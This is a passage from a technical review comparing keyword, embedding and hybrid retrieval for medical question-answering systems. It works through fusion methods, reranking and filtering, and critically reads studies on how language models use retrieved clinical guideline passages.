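For the invented patient, a passage on ciprofloxacin in poor kidney function covers the right drug class and organ, in much the same wording as the correct passage, but its dose is for another drug. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health, notes that embedding search can return passages on the right topic that lack critical qualifiers.

Drug names are one weak point of embedding search. In CliniQ, encoders performed poorly on drug queries, most of which were single words that appeared verbatim in the notes. This result concerns locating a drug's name and doesn't show how often an encoder confuses one drug with another.

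*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives an example of sentences about erlotinib, a cancer drug, that differed only in the trial and the measured value. Their embeddings had similarities above 0.97. In a test with groups of four near-identical documents, embedding search ranked the right one first only 20% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test used just 40 documents, all designed to be hard to tell apart, but the rows of a formulary's dosing table resemble each other in the same way, so embedding search could confuse them too.

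Numbers often distinguish one row from the next. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 encoders 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the encoder should place "20% stake" closer to the question than "5% stake". Across all the number formats tested, the encoders were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With two-digit whole numbers, the usual form of a creatinine clearance, the average was 52.5% and the best encoder reached 55.2%. BM25 can't compare numbers either, so a combined search still needs the relational tables described earlier.

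Negation is harder to judge because two tests seem to disagree about keyword search. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite a few words in each document so that it supported the opposite claim. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original above the edited version in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% and 56% for two recent encoders, which is close to chance. However, BM25 doesn't represent negation, and its score changes only when an edit adds or removes a query word or changes the passage's length. Favoring the original is also wrong when the question calls for the negated version.

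*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested search methods on pairs of documents that differed only in a negation, with a separate question for each document. A method passed if it ranked the right document first for both questions, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25, passed on 2% of the pairs, so it almost always preferred the same document for both questions. Most encoders also scored below 25%, and the best reached 39%.

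If a patient has a penicillin allergy, both the keyword search and the embedding search may rank advice for patients without the allergy as highly as advice for patients with it, and the merged list will then have the same error.

Filtering for negation may help find contradicting evidence more than changing the search method does. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that looked for abstracts contradicting a medical claim. Some versions kept only sentences with one of 23 common patterns of clinical negation before a classifier judged them. On a score that reaches 1 when the first result is always correct, the filtered versions got 0.77 with embeddings and 0.75 with BM25, while a merged search without the filter got 0.39. The improvement seems to come more from the filter, or from the larger pool of candidates that the filtered versions searched,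 than from keyword search, which the paper favors. Finding contradictions was much harder at full scale. On the official test, which used some 30 million abstracts, the BM25 version scored 8.57 out of 100 and still placed second among the teams.

### Designs called hybrid

Developers use the word "hybrid" for several designs. The simplest pools the results of the keyword and embedding searches. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes assistant that gives the language model the four best passages from BM25 and the four best from an embedding search. A strong result from either search always reaches the model, but when one search fails, up to half the passages are poor.

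Other designs merge the scores into one ranking. A weighted sum does this directly:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The setting α runs from 0 (keywords only) to 1 (embeddings only). A BM25 score might be 14, while a cosine similarity is never above 1, so the software has to put them on the same scale before combining them. The usual method, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest score among the candidates and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Another method, the z-score, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Bruch and colleagues proved that for any single query, switching between these two methods has the same effect as changing α. The selection of α therefore matters more than the scaling method, and they could set α well using a small number of questions with known answers.

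Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids scaling because it ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(d))

The sum covers every list in which passage d appears. The constant k is usually 60. *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024) traces this value to the 2009 paper that introduced RRF, where it gave the best average result, and adds that the best value depends on the application. Ryan and colleagues use 60 in their system for medical questions. Lewis, Thio and colleagues multiply each list's contribution by a weight.

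Stuhlmann and colleagues also call their system hybrid, but it uses BM25 to search the whole collection and then a neural reranker to reorder the best results. An embedding model processes the query and the passage separately, so it has to compress the passage without using the query. Their reranker, a cross-encoder, processes the two together and can compare each word of one with the words of the other. This takes far more computation, so it is practical only for a short list. On 24 million abstracts, searching and reranking took 0.39 seconds for 20 candidates, 0.82 seconds for 50 and 1.54 seconds for 100.

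This design searches the collection only with BM25, not with embeddings, and then reranks the results. If BM25 misses the levofloxacin entry because the clinician typed "Levaquin", the reranker never receives it. A study of this design therefore shows what reranking adds to keyword search but provides little evidence about merging two independent searches.

### How the exact entry can lose

In this example, the two searches rank three invented passages for the earlier query, "levofloxacin dose in renal impairment". Passage C advises giving less ciprofloxacin to people whose kidneys work poorly. It shares no important words with the query, so the keyword search doesn't return it.

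| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | RRF score with k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: levofloxacin doses in renal impairment | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |
| B: general advice on prescribing in renal impairment | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| C: ciprofloxacin for people with poor kidney function | Not listed | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

Passage A answers the question, but RRF ranks B first. A gains 0.0005 over B from its better keyword rank and loses 0.0014 from its worse embedding rank. B doesn't contain the word "levofloxacin", so its BM25 score may be far below A's, but RRF uses only the ranks and ignores the size of the gap. Bruch and colleagues criticize RRF for discarding this information.

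A large k also gives much more weight to appearing in both lists than to coming first in one. A passage ranked 61st by both searches would score 0.0165 and outrank C. This helps here because C is about the wrong drug, but it would hurt the "Levaquin" query, where the right entry might appear only in the embedding list.

### Moving the exact entry up

One remedy is to give the keyword list more weight. A overtakes B once the keyword weight is more than about 2.7 times the embedding weight. With weights of 3 and 1, A scores 0.0639 and B scores 0.0637. But the same weights would penalize the right entry when a clinician uses a brand name or an abbreviation.

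Reducing k is less promising. Bruch and colleagues found that a k of 5 ranked results slightly better than 60 on eight of nine general datasets and tied on the other. In this example, B would still rank above A with a k of 5, by 0.268 to 0.244, and A would come first only if k were below about 1.4. The team also tuned a separate k for each list, which improved results on data like that used for tuning but made them worse on most of the other datasets.

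A weighted sum of scores can preserve A's large keyword lead. Suppose the BM25 scores are 14 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C, and the cosine similarities are 0.74, 0.80 and 0.82. If the lowest similarity among all the candidates is 0.42, min-max scaling gives these results:

| Passage | Scaled keyword score | Scaled embedding score | Sum with α = 0.5 | Sum with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
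| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A scores much higher than B with equal weights, but B again scores higher when α is 0.8. Bruch and colleagues chose 0.8 because it worked well on three datasets used to train their encoder. At that setting, the weighted sum ranked results better than RRF on all nine datasets. A team that used the same value for a formulary search could still get a ranking that places the exact entry far down the list.

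No single α suits every question. On web search questions, Bruch and colleagues' ranking score was 0.454 with α fixed at 0.8, and would have been 0.547 with the best α for each question. A medical system might approximate the best α by giving keywords more weight when the query contains a drug name from its dictionary.

A label filter is more direct. If the software recognizes levofloxacin in the query and searches only records labeled with that drug, it excludes both B and C. But it also excludes NICE's warning against combining fluoroquinolones with corticosteroids, unless the filter also allows records labeled with the drug's class.

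A reranker can correct the order of the results without excluding any, and it can be used after either a merged search or a keyword search. Lewis, Thio and colleagues use one after RRF. A reranker processes the query together with each passage, so it would probably put A first, because A has both the drug and the kidney doses while B names no drug. Rerankers also handle negation better. In the tests by van den Elsen and colleagues, the best cross-encoder passed on 65% of the pairs, and a general language model prompted to order the documents passed on 77%. MedCPT's reranker accepts only 512 tokens for the query and passage together, so the last rows of a long dosing table may be cut off.

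If the system passes ten passages to the model, A is included in second place and none of these corrections is needed. A is more likely to be left out when many guidelines repeat the same general advice. Suppose 15 passages like B take places 2 to 16 in the keyword list and 1 to 15 in the embedding list, and A is 1st by keyword and 40th by embedding. With k at 60, RRF ranks A 16th. A reranker applied to the first 50 results can still move A up, but one applied to only the first ten cannot.

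## Whether combined search finds the right passage more often

In the largest of these tests on clinical guidelines, combined keyword and embedding search found the right passage only slightly more often than embedding search alone. Other tests had conflicting results on whether combining them helps at all, and several papers that favor combined search never compared it with keyword search and embedding search separately. Tests usually measure recall at k, the share of relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If each question has one right passage, recall at 10 is the percentage of questions for which that passage is in the first ten results.

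### 7,901 questions about NICE guidelines

Lewis, Thio and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, write one question for each clinically relevant passage in their NICE collection. They used 15% of the 9,296 questions to tune BM25 and the remaining 7,901 for the test. For each test question, the search had to find the passage the question was written from among all 10,195 passages. The embeddings in the main comparison came from Voyage-3-Large, a commercial encoder.

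| Search method | Right passage first | In the first 5 | In the first 10 | In the first 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| Embeddings | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Both, merged | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Both, merged and reranked | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The recall figures highlighted in the paper's abstract, 81% at 1 and 99.1% at 10, come from the last row, which includes a reranker. Merging keyword and embedding results without a reranker put the right passage in the first ten for about 32 more questions than embedding search alone did. Embedding search had missed about 119 questions, so merging removed roughly a quarter of the misses.

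But merging also reduced the number of questions with the right passage in first place by about 150. BM25 ranked the right passage first less than half the time, and adding its weaker rankings through reciprocal rank fusion lowered some results that the embeddings had ranked correctly. Merging would slightly help a system that gives the model ten passages but hurt one that gives it only the top passage.

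The small gain in recall at 10 may not depend on keywords. When the team merged Voyage-3-Large with a second encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, instead of BM25, recall at 10 was 98.8%, almost the same as with BM25. The right passage never ranked lower than 70th, compared with 185th when they merged Voyage-3-Large with BM25 and 251st when they used it alone. Adding any reasonably good second ranking may therefore bring some missed passages into the top ten.

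Reranking made a much larger difference to recall at 1, raising it by 11 points. The team did not test a reranker after embedding search alone, so the 81% isn't evidence for hybrid retrieval. The table suggests that merging could have contributed only a little, because the reranker reordered just the first 15 results, and merging put the right passage among those 15 for about 16 more questions than embedding search did.

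The choice of encoder also mattered more than merging for ranking the right passage first. Across the four encoders the team tested, recall at 1 ranged from 61.5% to 71.8% and recall at 10 from 97.0% to 98.5%. Even the weakest encoder beat BM25 on both measures.

### Questions written from the passages

Clinicians would probably see lower figures than these, because GPT-4.1-Nano wrote each question from the passage itself. Given a formulary entry on levofloxacin in renal impairment, a model might write "What dose of levofloxacin should adults with renal impairment receive?", which repeats the entry's main words. The clinician in the earlier example used almost none of those words when typing "Levaquin for CAP, bad kidneys, how much?"

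Shared vocabulary should help BM25 most. BM25 still came last, so this bias can't explain its poor result, and it might do even worse on questions that clinicians phrase in their own way. But GPT-4.1-Nano was told to begin each question with a word such as "What" or "How", which excludes terse searches such as "levofloxacin renal dose". Those searches contain little except the important keywords and may suit BM25 well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much merging would help with real questions.

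Writing each question from one passage also guarantees that one passage can answer it. The test therefore had no questions like the one about the invented patient with pneumonia, which requires finding the drug in NICE guidance and the adjusted dose in the BNF. Lewis, Thio and colleagues acknowledge that answering real questions often requires several sources.

The scoring may make the results look worse than they are, because it counts only the passage each question was based on as right. Guidelines often repeat their advice, so another passage may answer the question just as well. The team examined questions for which the right passage ranked low and found that this was usually because the question was too vague to identify the passage. "When should treatment be reviewed?", for example, could fit dozens of guidelines.

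In a fairer test, clinicians would write questions from real cases without seeing the passages, and other clinicians would mark every passage that helps answer each question. This would cost far more than generating 9,296 questions automatically, which is probably why researchers often use generated questions.

### Diabetes guidelines in Korean and English

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reliability*, built a hybrid system for the 2023 guidelines of the Korean and American diabetes associations. They measured only retrieval, and they scored keyword search and embedding search separately. They did not test any generated answers, although the paper's subtitle refers to "minimizing hallucinations".

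The team cut the guidelines into 1,000-character passages, and GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from them. A panel of diabetes experts kept only the pairs that every member approved. This guards against wrong or useless questions, but GPT-4o still worded them after reading the passages. Judging by the paper's scores, there were only 49 Korean questions and 48 American ones, so each question accounts for about two percentage points.

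The researchers compared 11 encoders with two versions of BM25. One used a Korean tokenizer, which splits text into the units BM25 counts, and the other used an English stemmer, which reduces words to their roots. This table gives recall for both versions and for the encoder they chose for each guideline.

| Guideline and search method | First result | First 3 | First 10 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
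| Korean, embeddings | 42.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Korean, BM25 with Korean tokenizer | 30.6% | 44.9% | 63.3% | 98.0% |
| Korean, BM25 with English stemmer | 24.5% | 42.9% | 69.4% | 89.8% |
| American, embeddings | 58.3% | 91.7% | 97.9% | 100% |
| American, BM25 with Korean tokenizer | 54.2% | 70.8% | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| American, BM25 with English stemmer | 50.0% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues then pooled the results of the two searches. For the Korean guideline, they took the top three passages from the embedding search and the top 50 from BM25. For the American one, they took the top passage from the embedding search and the top ten from BM25. They state that this improved coverage while maintaining precision, but they give no score for either combination.

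Judging by each search's separate scores, pooling the results could have helped only a little. On the Korean guideline, the first 50 embedding search results included every right passage, so a pool of up to 53 couldn't do better. On the American guideline, the first ten results from either search included the right passage for 47 of the 48 questions, so a pool of up to 11 could add one question at most. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, would be only about one in 50 for the Korean pool.

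The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question a score of 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, then averages the scores. Including more results cannot lower this average. The reported score for embeddings on the American guideline falls from 0.583 with one result to 0.114 with ten, so the calculation must contain an error. Recall doesn't depend on the order of the results, so it is the safer figure to compare.

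BM25 can perform quite differently depending on the tokenizer. Korean attaches particles to nouns, so a tokenizer that doesn't separate them can treat one drug name as several words. The Korean tokenizer did better on the Korean guideline at one, three and 50 results, but worse at ten. On the American guideline, the English stemmer matched the embeddings at ten results, while the Korean tokenizer was eight points behind. That gap is only four questions, but it is enough to change whether keyword search looks competitive.

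### Research abstracts

Keyword search did much better than embedding search when Stuhlmann and colleagues tested both on 2.4 million abstracts of medical papers. Their questions came from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which experts list the abstracts that support each answer. Keyword search with BM25 found 53.7% of the listed abstracts, and embedding search with MedCPT found 27.3%.

Their "hybrid" method, BM25 followed by MedCPT's reranker, found 56.7%. The three-point gain therefore comes from reranking, and the researchers did not test a merged list of keyword and embedding results.

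They also gave the retrieved abstracts to GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and checked its answers. It answered correctly 72% of the time with BM25, 83% with MedCPT and 86% with BM25 and the reranker. MedCPT found only about half as many of the listed abstracts as BM25, yet it led to more correct answers.

Higher recall did not lead directly to better answers. One possible reason is that some useful abstracts were not on the experts' lists. Another is that the MedCPT system also reranked its results and discarded those that seemed irrelevant, so GPT-3.5 received fewer poor ones.

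### Exam questions with conflicting results

Ryan and colleagues report the most favorable result for merging. Their system, Self-MedRAG, uses reciprocal rank fusion to merge results from BM25 and Contriever, a general-purpose encoder, and gives the passages to a DeepSeek language model. They tested it on 1,000 questions from the benchmarks PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, and MedQA, which uses questions from American medical licensing exams.

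| Search method | Correct on PubMedQA | Correct on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 66.8% | 41.7% |
| MedCPT embeddings | 66.0% | 39.9% |
| Contriever embeddings | 67.9% | 43.3% |
| BM25 and Contriever, merged | 69.1% | 80.0% |

The 1.2-point gain on PubMedQA amounts to at most 12 questions, small enough to be due to chance. F1, which balances false positives against false negatives, barely changed, from 64.41 to 64.45.

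The MedQA result, by contrast, is too large to explain easily. Ryan and colleagues credit the broader evidence in the merged list. But a merged list contains only passages that one of the two searches had already found, and each search alone led to about 42% correct answers. They did not report how the language model performed without retrieval. In a separate study, a model with only eight billion parameters got 55.5% on MedQA with no passages. The low scores for the single searches may therefore reflect a problem with those runs, such as passages that misled the model or a fault in how the software extracted its answers.

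Self-MedRAG also has a checking step, and on PubMedQA this helped much more than merging. The language model writes an answer with a rationale, and a smaller model checks each statement in the rationale against the passages. If the passages support fewer than 70% of the statements, the system adds the unsupported ones to the query and searches again. This raised accuracy to 79.8% on PubMedQA and 83.3% on MedQA.

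Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) reported the 55.5% in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* and found that merging made answers worse. They tested 40 versions of a system on all 1,273 MedQA exam questions, using medical textbooks as the source. In most versions, a small medical language model received up to six passages and chose an answer.

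The best version used embedding search, a reranker and an automatic rewrite of each question. It scored 60.49% (95% confidence interval 57.8% to 63.2%), and the best hybrid version scored 59.31% (56.6% to 62.0%). The intervals mostly overlap. The two versions also used different encoders, MedEmbed and BGE, so the difference in scores may not be due to the search method alone.

The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison, with four pairs of versions that differ only in whether they merged BM25 with the embeddings. The section filter in this table first narrows the search to the most relevant parts of the textbooks.

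| Encoder and other steps | Embeddings | Merged with BM25 | Runtime when merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed, with rewriting, reranker and section filter | 60.5% | 58.5% | 7.8 times as long |
| BGE, with rewriting, reranker and section filter | 60.2% | 59.3% | 3.6 times as long |
| BGE, with rewriting and reranker | 59.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 times as long |
| BGE, with none of these steps | 59.1% | 55.3% | 6.7 times as long |

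Merging lowered the score in every pair, by 10 to 48 questions, or 1.85 percentage points on average. In the last row it removed the whole benefit of retrieval, since the same model scored 55.5% without any passages. The four pairs are not independent tests, because they use the same questions and three use the same encoder. Sultana and colleagues ran a paired statistical test comparing retrieval with no retrieval but did not report one comparing hybrid with embedding search. They measured only the final answers, so it's unclear whether the merged search found fewer relevant passages or found passages that distracted the model.

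The long runtimes are probably due more to the software than to hybrid retrieval. In the second row, BM25 added about 1.8 seconds per question, but it ran far faster for Stuhlmann and colleagues, who used a dedicated search engine.

### Searching for similar patients

Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, compared the two kinds of search on a different task, finding earlier patients whose treatment might guide a prescription. Their system recommends drugs for people with Parkinson's disease. It drafts a prescription, picks out up to two important phrases from the patient's notes and finds earlier patients whose notes contain similar phrases. It then revises the draft based on what doctors prescribed for those patients.

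The test covered 767 visits by 64 patients and treated the doctor's prescriptions as the correct answers. F1 here combines the share of recommended drugs that the doctor prescribed with the share of prescribed drugs that the system recommended. F1 was 81.0 with embedding search and 79.0 with BM25. Huh and colleagues did not report a hybrid version, so the result doesn't show whether combining the searches would have helped.

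Even the advantage of embeddings over BM25 is hard to interpret. Choosing earlier patients at random gave a score of 79.1, slightly better than BM25, and copying the patient's last prescription gave 80.1. Retrieval has little influence on the score because the system keeps existing drugs by default. It correctly kept 99.9% of the drugs that doctors continued but recommended only 0.9% of the drugs they added. A test limited to visits where the treatment changed would better measure the effect of the search.

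### Why the results disagree

The gain from merging depends partly on how often the better search fails. On the NICE passages, embeddings missed only 1.5% of questions at ten results, so adding even a perfect second search could have helped very little. Merging helps most when the two searches fail on different questions. If their failures in the NICE test had been unrelated, both would have missed the right passage for only about 13 questions, but the merged list missed it for about 87. Some questions were probably too vague for either search, and for others merging may have pushed a correct result below tenth place.

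The collection and the encoder also matter, but their effects can't be separated here because the two experiments differed in both, as well as in the kinds of questions. Embeddings did much better than BM25 on NICE's 10,195 passages but much worse on 2.4 million abstracts. The abstracts are much harder to search, because ten results cover only about one in 240,000 of them, compared with one in 1,000 of the NICE passages. A hospital's formulary and guidelines would be closer in size to the NICE collection, so that experiment is more relevant.

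The poor result on exam questions may be partly because they tell long stories about patients, which give BM25 many irrelevant words to match. An example from Sultana and colleagues describes a boy with asthma whose symptoms get worse in spring, when he plays in his mother's garden. A keyword search ranks passages that mention gardens or flowers higher, even if they don't discuss the immune response the question is about. The researchers' rewriting step reduced the story to a few technical terms, but the system also searched with the original question. A hospital system that uses a patient's whole record as its query could have the same problem.

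The fusion method also affects the results. Both studies of exam questions used reciprocal rank fusion, which did worse than a weighted sum in tests by Bruch and colleagues. Sultana and colleagues therefore measured losses for only one fusion method, and a different method or weight might have reduced them.

Rerankers can hide the benefit or harm of merging. With BGE embeddings, merging lowered the score by 3.8 points when the system had neither a reranker nor query rewriting, and by less than one point when it had both. A reranker can move irrelevant keyword matches down the list before the results reach the language model. So a test of hybrid retrieval needs to use the same reranker, or none, in every version it compares.

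### A weight chosen from 15 cases

Developers still have to choose a weight, often with little data. The system in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* (Long, Wang and Yang, 2026) searches 2,847 passages on hip disease from guidelines, research articles and other sources. It ranks them by a weighted sum with α set to 0.6, which slightly favors embeddings, and gives the language model the top eight. The team chose these settings using 15 cases and tested the system on 74 others.

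Keeping the 15 tuning cases out of the test was good practice, because tuning and testing on the same cases would have inflated the results. But with 15 cases, getting one more right changes accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. In the NICE experiment, the gain from merging was 0.4 points at ten results. Bruch and colleagues found that a small tuning set was enough, so 0.6 may be a reasonable choice, but it may not suit another collection or a system that scales its scores differently.

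The system diagnosed 85.1% of the 74 cases correctly, but only 6 of the 13 complex ones. Long and colleagues did not report results for keyword search or embedding search alone, so these results do not show whether combining them helped.

*A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026) also doesn't compare hybrid search with embedding search alone. It tested 25 questions about medical language processing on a system that searched five documents, and every question went through the same hybrid search and reranker. A language model judged that the retrieved text supported all 200 claims in the answers, but embedding search alone might have achieved the same perfect score.

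A hospital could run the missing comparison on its own documents by switching off one search at a time and leaving everything else unchanged. It would need many questions to detect a small benefit, since a gain the size of NICE's 0.4 points would amount to two questions out of 500.

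## How the language model uses the retrieved passages

Even when a search finds the right passage, the language model may not use it. Medical experts who checked this step by hand found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cited only about half of the relevant passages in its prompt, and that most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Its answers also contained errors more often than when it had no passages. Newer models use guideline text much better, but they still do worse when the prompt contains far more text than they need to answer the question.

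### What goes into the prompt

Developers choose how many passages the model receives, their order and what the model may do with them. For the invented patient with pneumonia, part of the prompt might look like this:

> Answer only from the passages below. After each claim, give the number of the passage that supports it.
>
> Passage 1. NICE pneumonia guideline, adults with penicillin allergy, high severity: levofloxacin, 500 mg twice a day for five days.
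>
> Passage 2. Formulary entry for levofloxacin: doses by creatinine clearance.

Other prompts are less strict. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gave models 16 passages with source details and asked for a numbered citation after each statement that needed one, but also allowed them to cite other sources. GPT-4o took 10% of its citations from memory, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, took 38%. The researchers could not verify 13% of the sources GPT-4o cited from memory or 77% of Llama's, many of which had made-up titles or authors. If a prompt allows only passage numbers, software can reject any citation that matches no supplied passage, but this check doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim.

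The simplest approach is to give the model the passages in the order the search ranked them. Position can matter because models often underuse details buried in a long input, according to research cited in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) sorted passages from patients' records by date because earlier research had found that this helped. A guideline has no timeline, but keeping its passages in their original order would at least put a dosing table before its notes.

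### Why more passages can make answers worse

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but the extra text may distract the model. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* measured both effects. The Google researchers used a language model to write patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work with a monograph for each condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash then chose monographs from a list of 354 titles and wrote a plan for the patient with the full text of those monographs in its prompt. The same model, with a different prompt, judged whether each plan followed the guidance.

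With no monograph, 83.1% of the plans did. With one, 87.0% did, although the model chose the monograph the scenario was based on only 58.3% of the time. Letting it choose more made it more likely to include the right one, but the plans barely improved beyond a limit of three. With a limit of nine, the model chose about six on average, at least five of which were competing monographs.

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 100 yes, no or maybe questions from PubMedQA. According to an LLM judge, every search method had found enough information to answer these questions. The models answered with no passages, with the retrieved passages, and with the retrieved passages plus 20 unrelated documents added as distractors. In this table, "merged" means BM25 and MedCPT embeddings combined by reciprocal rank fusion.

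| Model | No passages | BM25 | Merged | Merged, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 54% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 49% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 35% | 24% |

Relevant passages helped the two Llama models a lot but did not help the Qwen models. Merging did no better than BM25 for four of the five models. Every model scored lower with unrelated documents than with no passages, and most scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The extra text may therefore have disrupted how the models responded, not only their medical reasoning.

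Searches also rarely return twenty wholly unrelated documents. A search for levofloxacin doses is more likely to return ciprofloxacin doses, which the model could more easily mistake for the answer.

The best number of passages varies by model. In a separate test with BM25, Mistral 7B got steadily worse beyond three passages, while Llama 3.1 70B did best with at least 25. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to retest the number of passages.

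### Eighteen experts and 800 answers

Kim and colleagues divided the process into retrieval, selection and answering so they could tell a failed search from a failure to use its results. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, each with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments, such as whether a passage supported a statement.

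MedCPT retrieved the 16 passages for each question from a large collection that included PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The search used only embeddings, so the expert evaluation provides no evidence about hybrid retrieval.

Each question had a reference answer with about ten essential statements. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of them. This table shows rounded averages per question, with GPT-4o's results in the last two rows.

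| Measure | Average count | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision: retrieved passages that were relevant | 3.5 of 16 | 22% |
| Coverage: essential statements that the passages supported | About 3 of 10 | 33% |
| Selection precision: cited passages that were relevant | 1.8 of 4.4 | 41% |
| Selection recall: relevant passages that the model cited | 1.8 of 3.5 | 49% |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Llama's selection precision was similar to GPT-4o's, at 43%, but its recall was only 28%.

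The experts also measured factuality, which is whether the claims are true regardless of what the passages contain. The average answer contained about 20 checkable claims. If one of the 20 is false, 95% of the claims are correct, but the answer as a whole counts as wrong.

GPT-4o scored 68% on whole answers without retrieval and 62% with it, or 12 fewer correct answers out of 200. The paper's abstract describes this as a drop of "up to 6%". Its share of correct statements fell by only 1.6 percentage points, or roughly one extra false statement for every three answers. Llama's scores fell by 1.0 point on whole answers and 1.9 points on statements.

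These losses are small, so chance may explain part of them, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. But the same expert judged all four answers to each question, which makes the comparison fairer.

The losses in coverage came mainly from searches that found no passage supporting an essential statement. In those cases, GPT-4o's coverage of such statements fell from 64.2% without retrieval to 62.1% with it, and Llama's fell from 51.3% to 44.8%, as the models left out facts they had included without retrieval. When a passage supported the statement and the model cited it, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 68.2% to 71.7% and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. The passages supported only a third of the essential statements, so retrieval could reduce coverage on many more statements than it could improve.

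Some errors were easy to trace. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models correctly gave the length of the illness from memory, but gave the length of the flu season with retrieval. A collection limited to formularies and guidelines would exclude text about comic-book characters, which is one reason its results may be better.

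### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' labels for 3,200 pairs of questions and passages to classify each new passage as relevant or not. In testing, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of the relevant ones. Those figures were 48% and 57% before the training. The filter still discards about a third of the relevant passages, which in a dosing system could include the adjustment for poor kidney function.

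The other remedy was to rewrite the query. The model first answers the question step by step without retrieved passages, and the system then searches with that answer instead of the question. This can cut irrelevant details from a long patient story and add medical terms to a short question. On MedQA exam questions, rewriting the query raised the share of retrieved passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

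A wrong first answer can also misdirect the search. If the model's draft for the invented patient recommends doxycycline, the search will look for doxycycline. The researchers didn't add the original question back to the query, because the combined text was often too long for the encoder.

They tested both remedies together on five sets of multiple-choice questions. This table shows Llama's scores with the combined remedies and with plain retrieval, both using the number of passages that worked best for the combined remedies.

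| Test | No passages | Plain retrieval | Filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

Plain retrieval produced 9.2 points of the 12-point MedMCQA gain that the abstract highlights. MedQA is better evidence for filtering and rewriting, because plain retrieval lowered the score there. With 16 passages, filtering alone raised the MedQA score to 72.0%, rewriting alone to 73.4% and both together to 76.2%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA but nothing on the other three tests, where it already scored at least 86%.

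Filtering and rewriting also worked with keyword search. With 16 passages from BM25, they raised Llama's MedQA score from 61.0% to 71.6%. The team tested BM25 and a newer encoder separately but never combined them. The experts didn't check any answers written with filtering and rewriting, and the exam scores don't show whether these remedies would have restored the lost factuality.

### Later tests

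Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a near-replication that included hybrid retrieval. When they used it to search medical textbooks, all five models scored 1.2 to 4.2 points lower on multiple-choice questions than with no passages. The paper's accuracy tables are inconsistent by a point or more, so the smallest of these losses may not be real. No search method was consistently best. The study is from 2026, but its models date from 2024, like those of Kim and colleagues.

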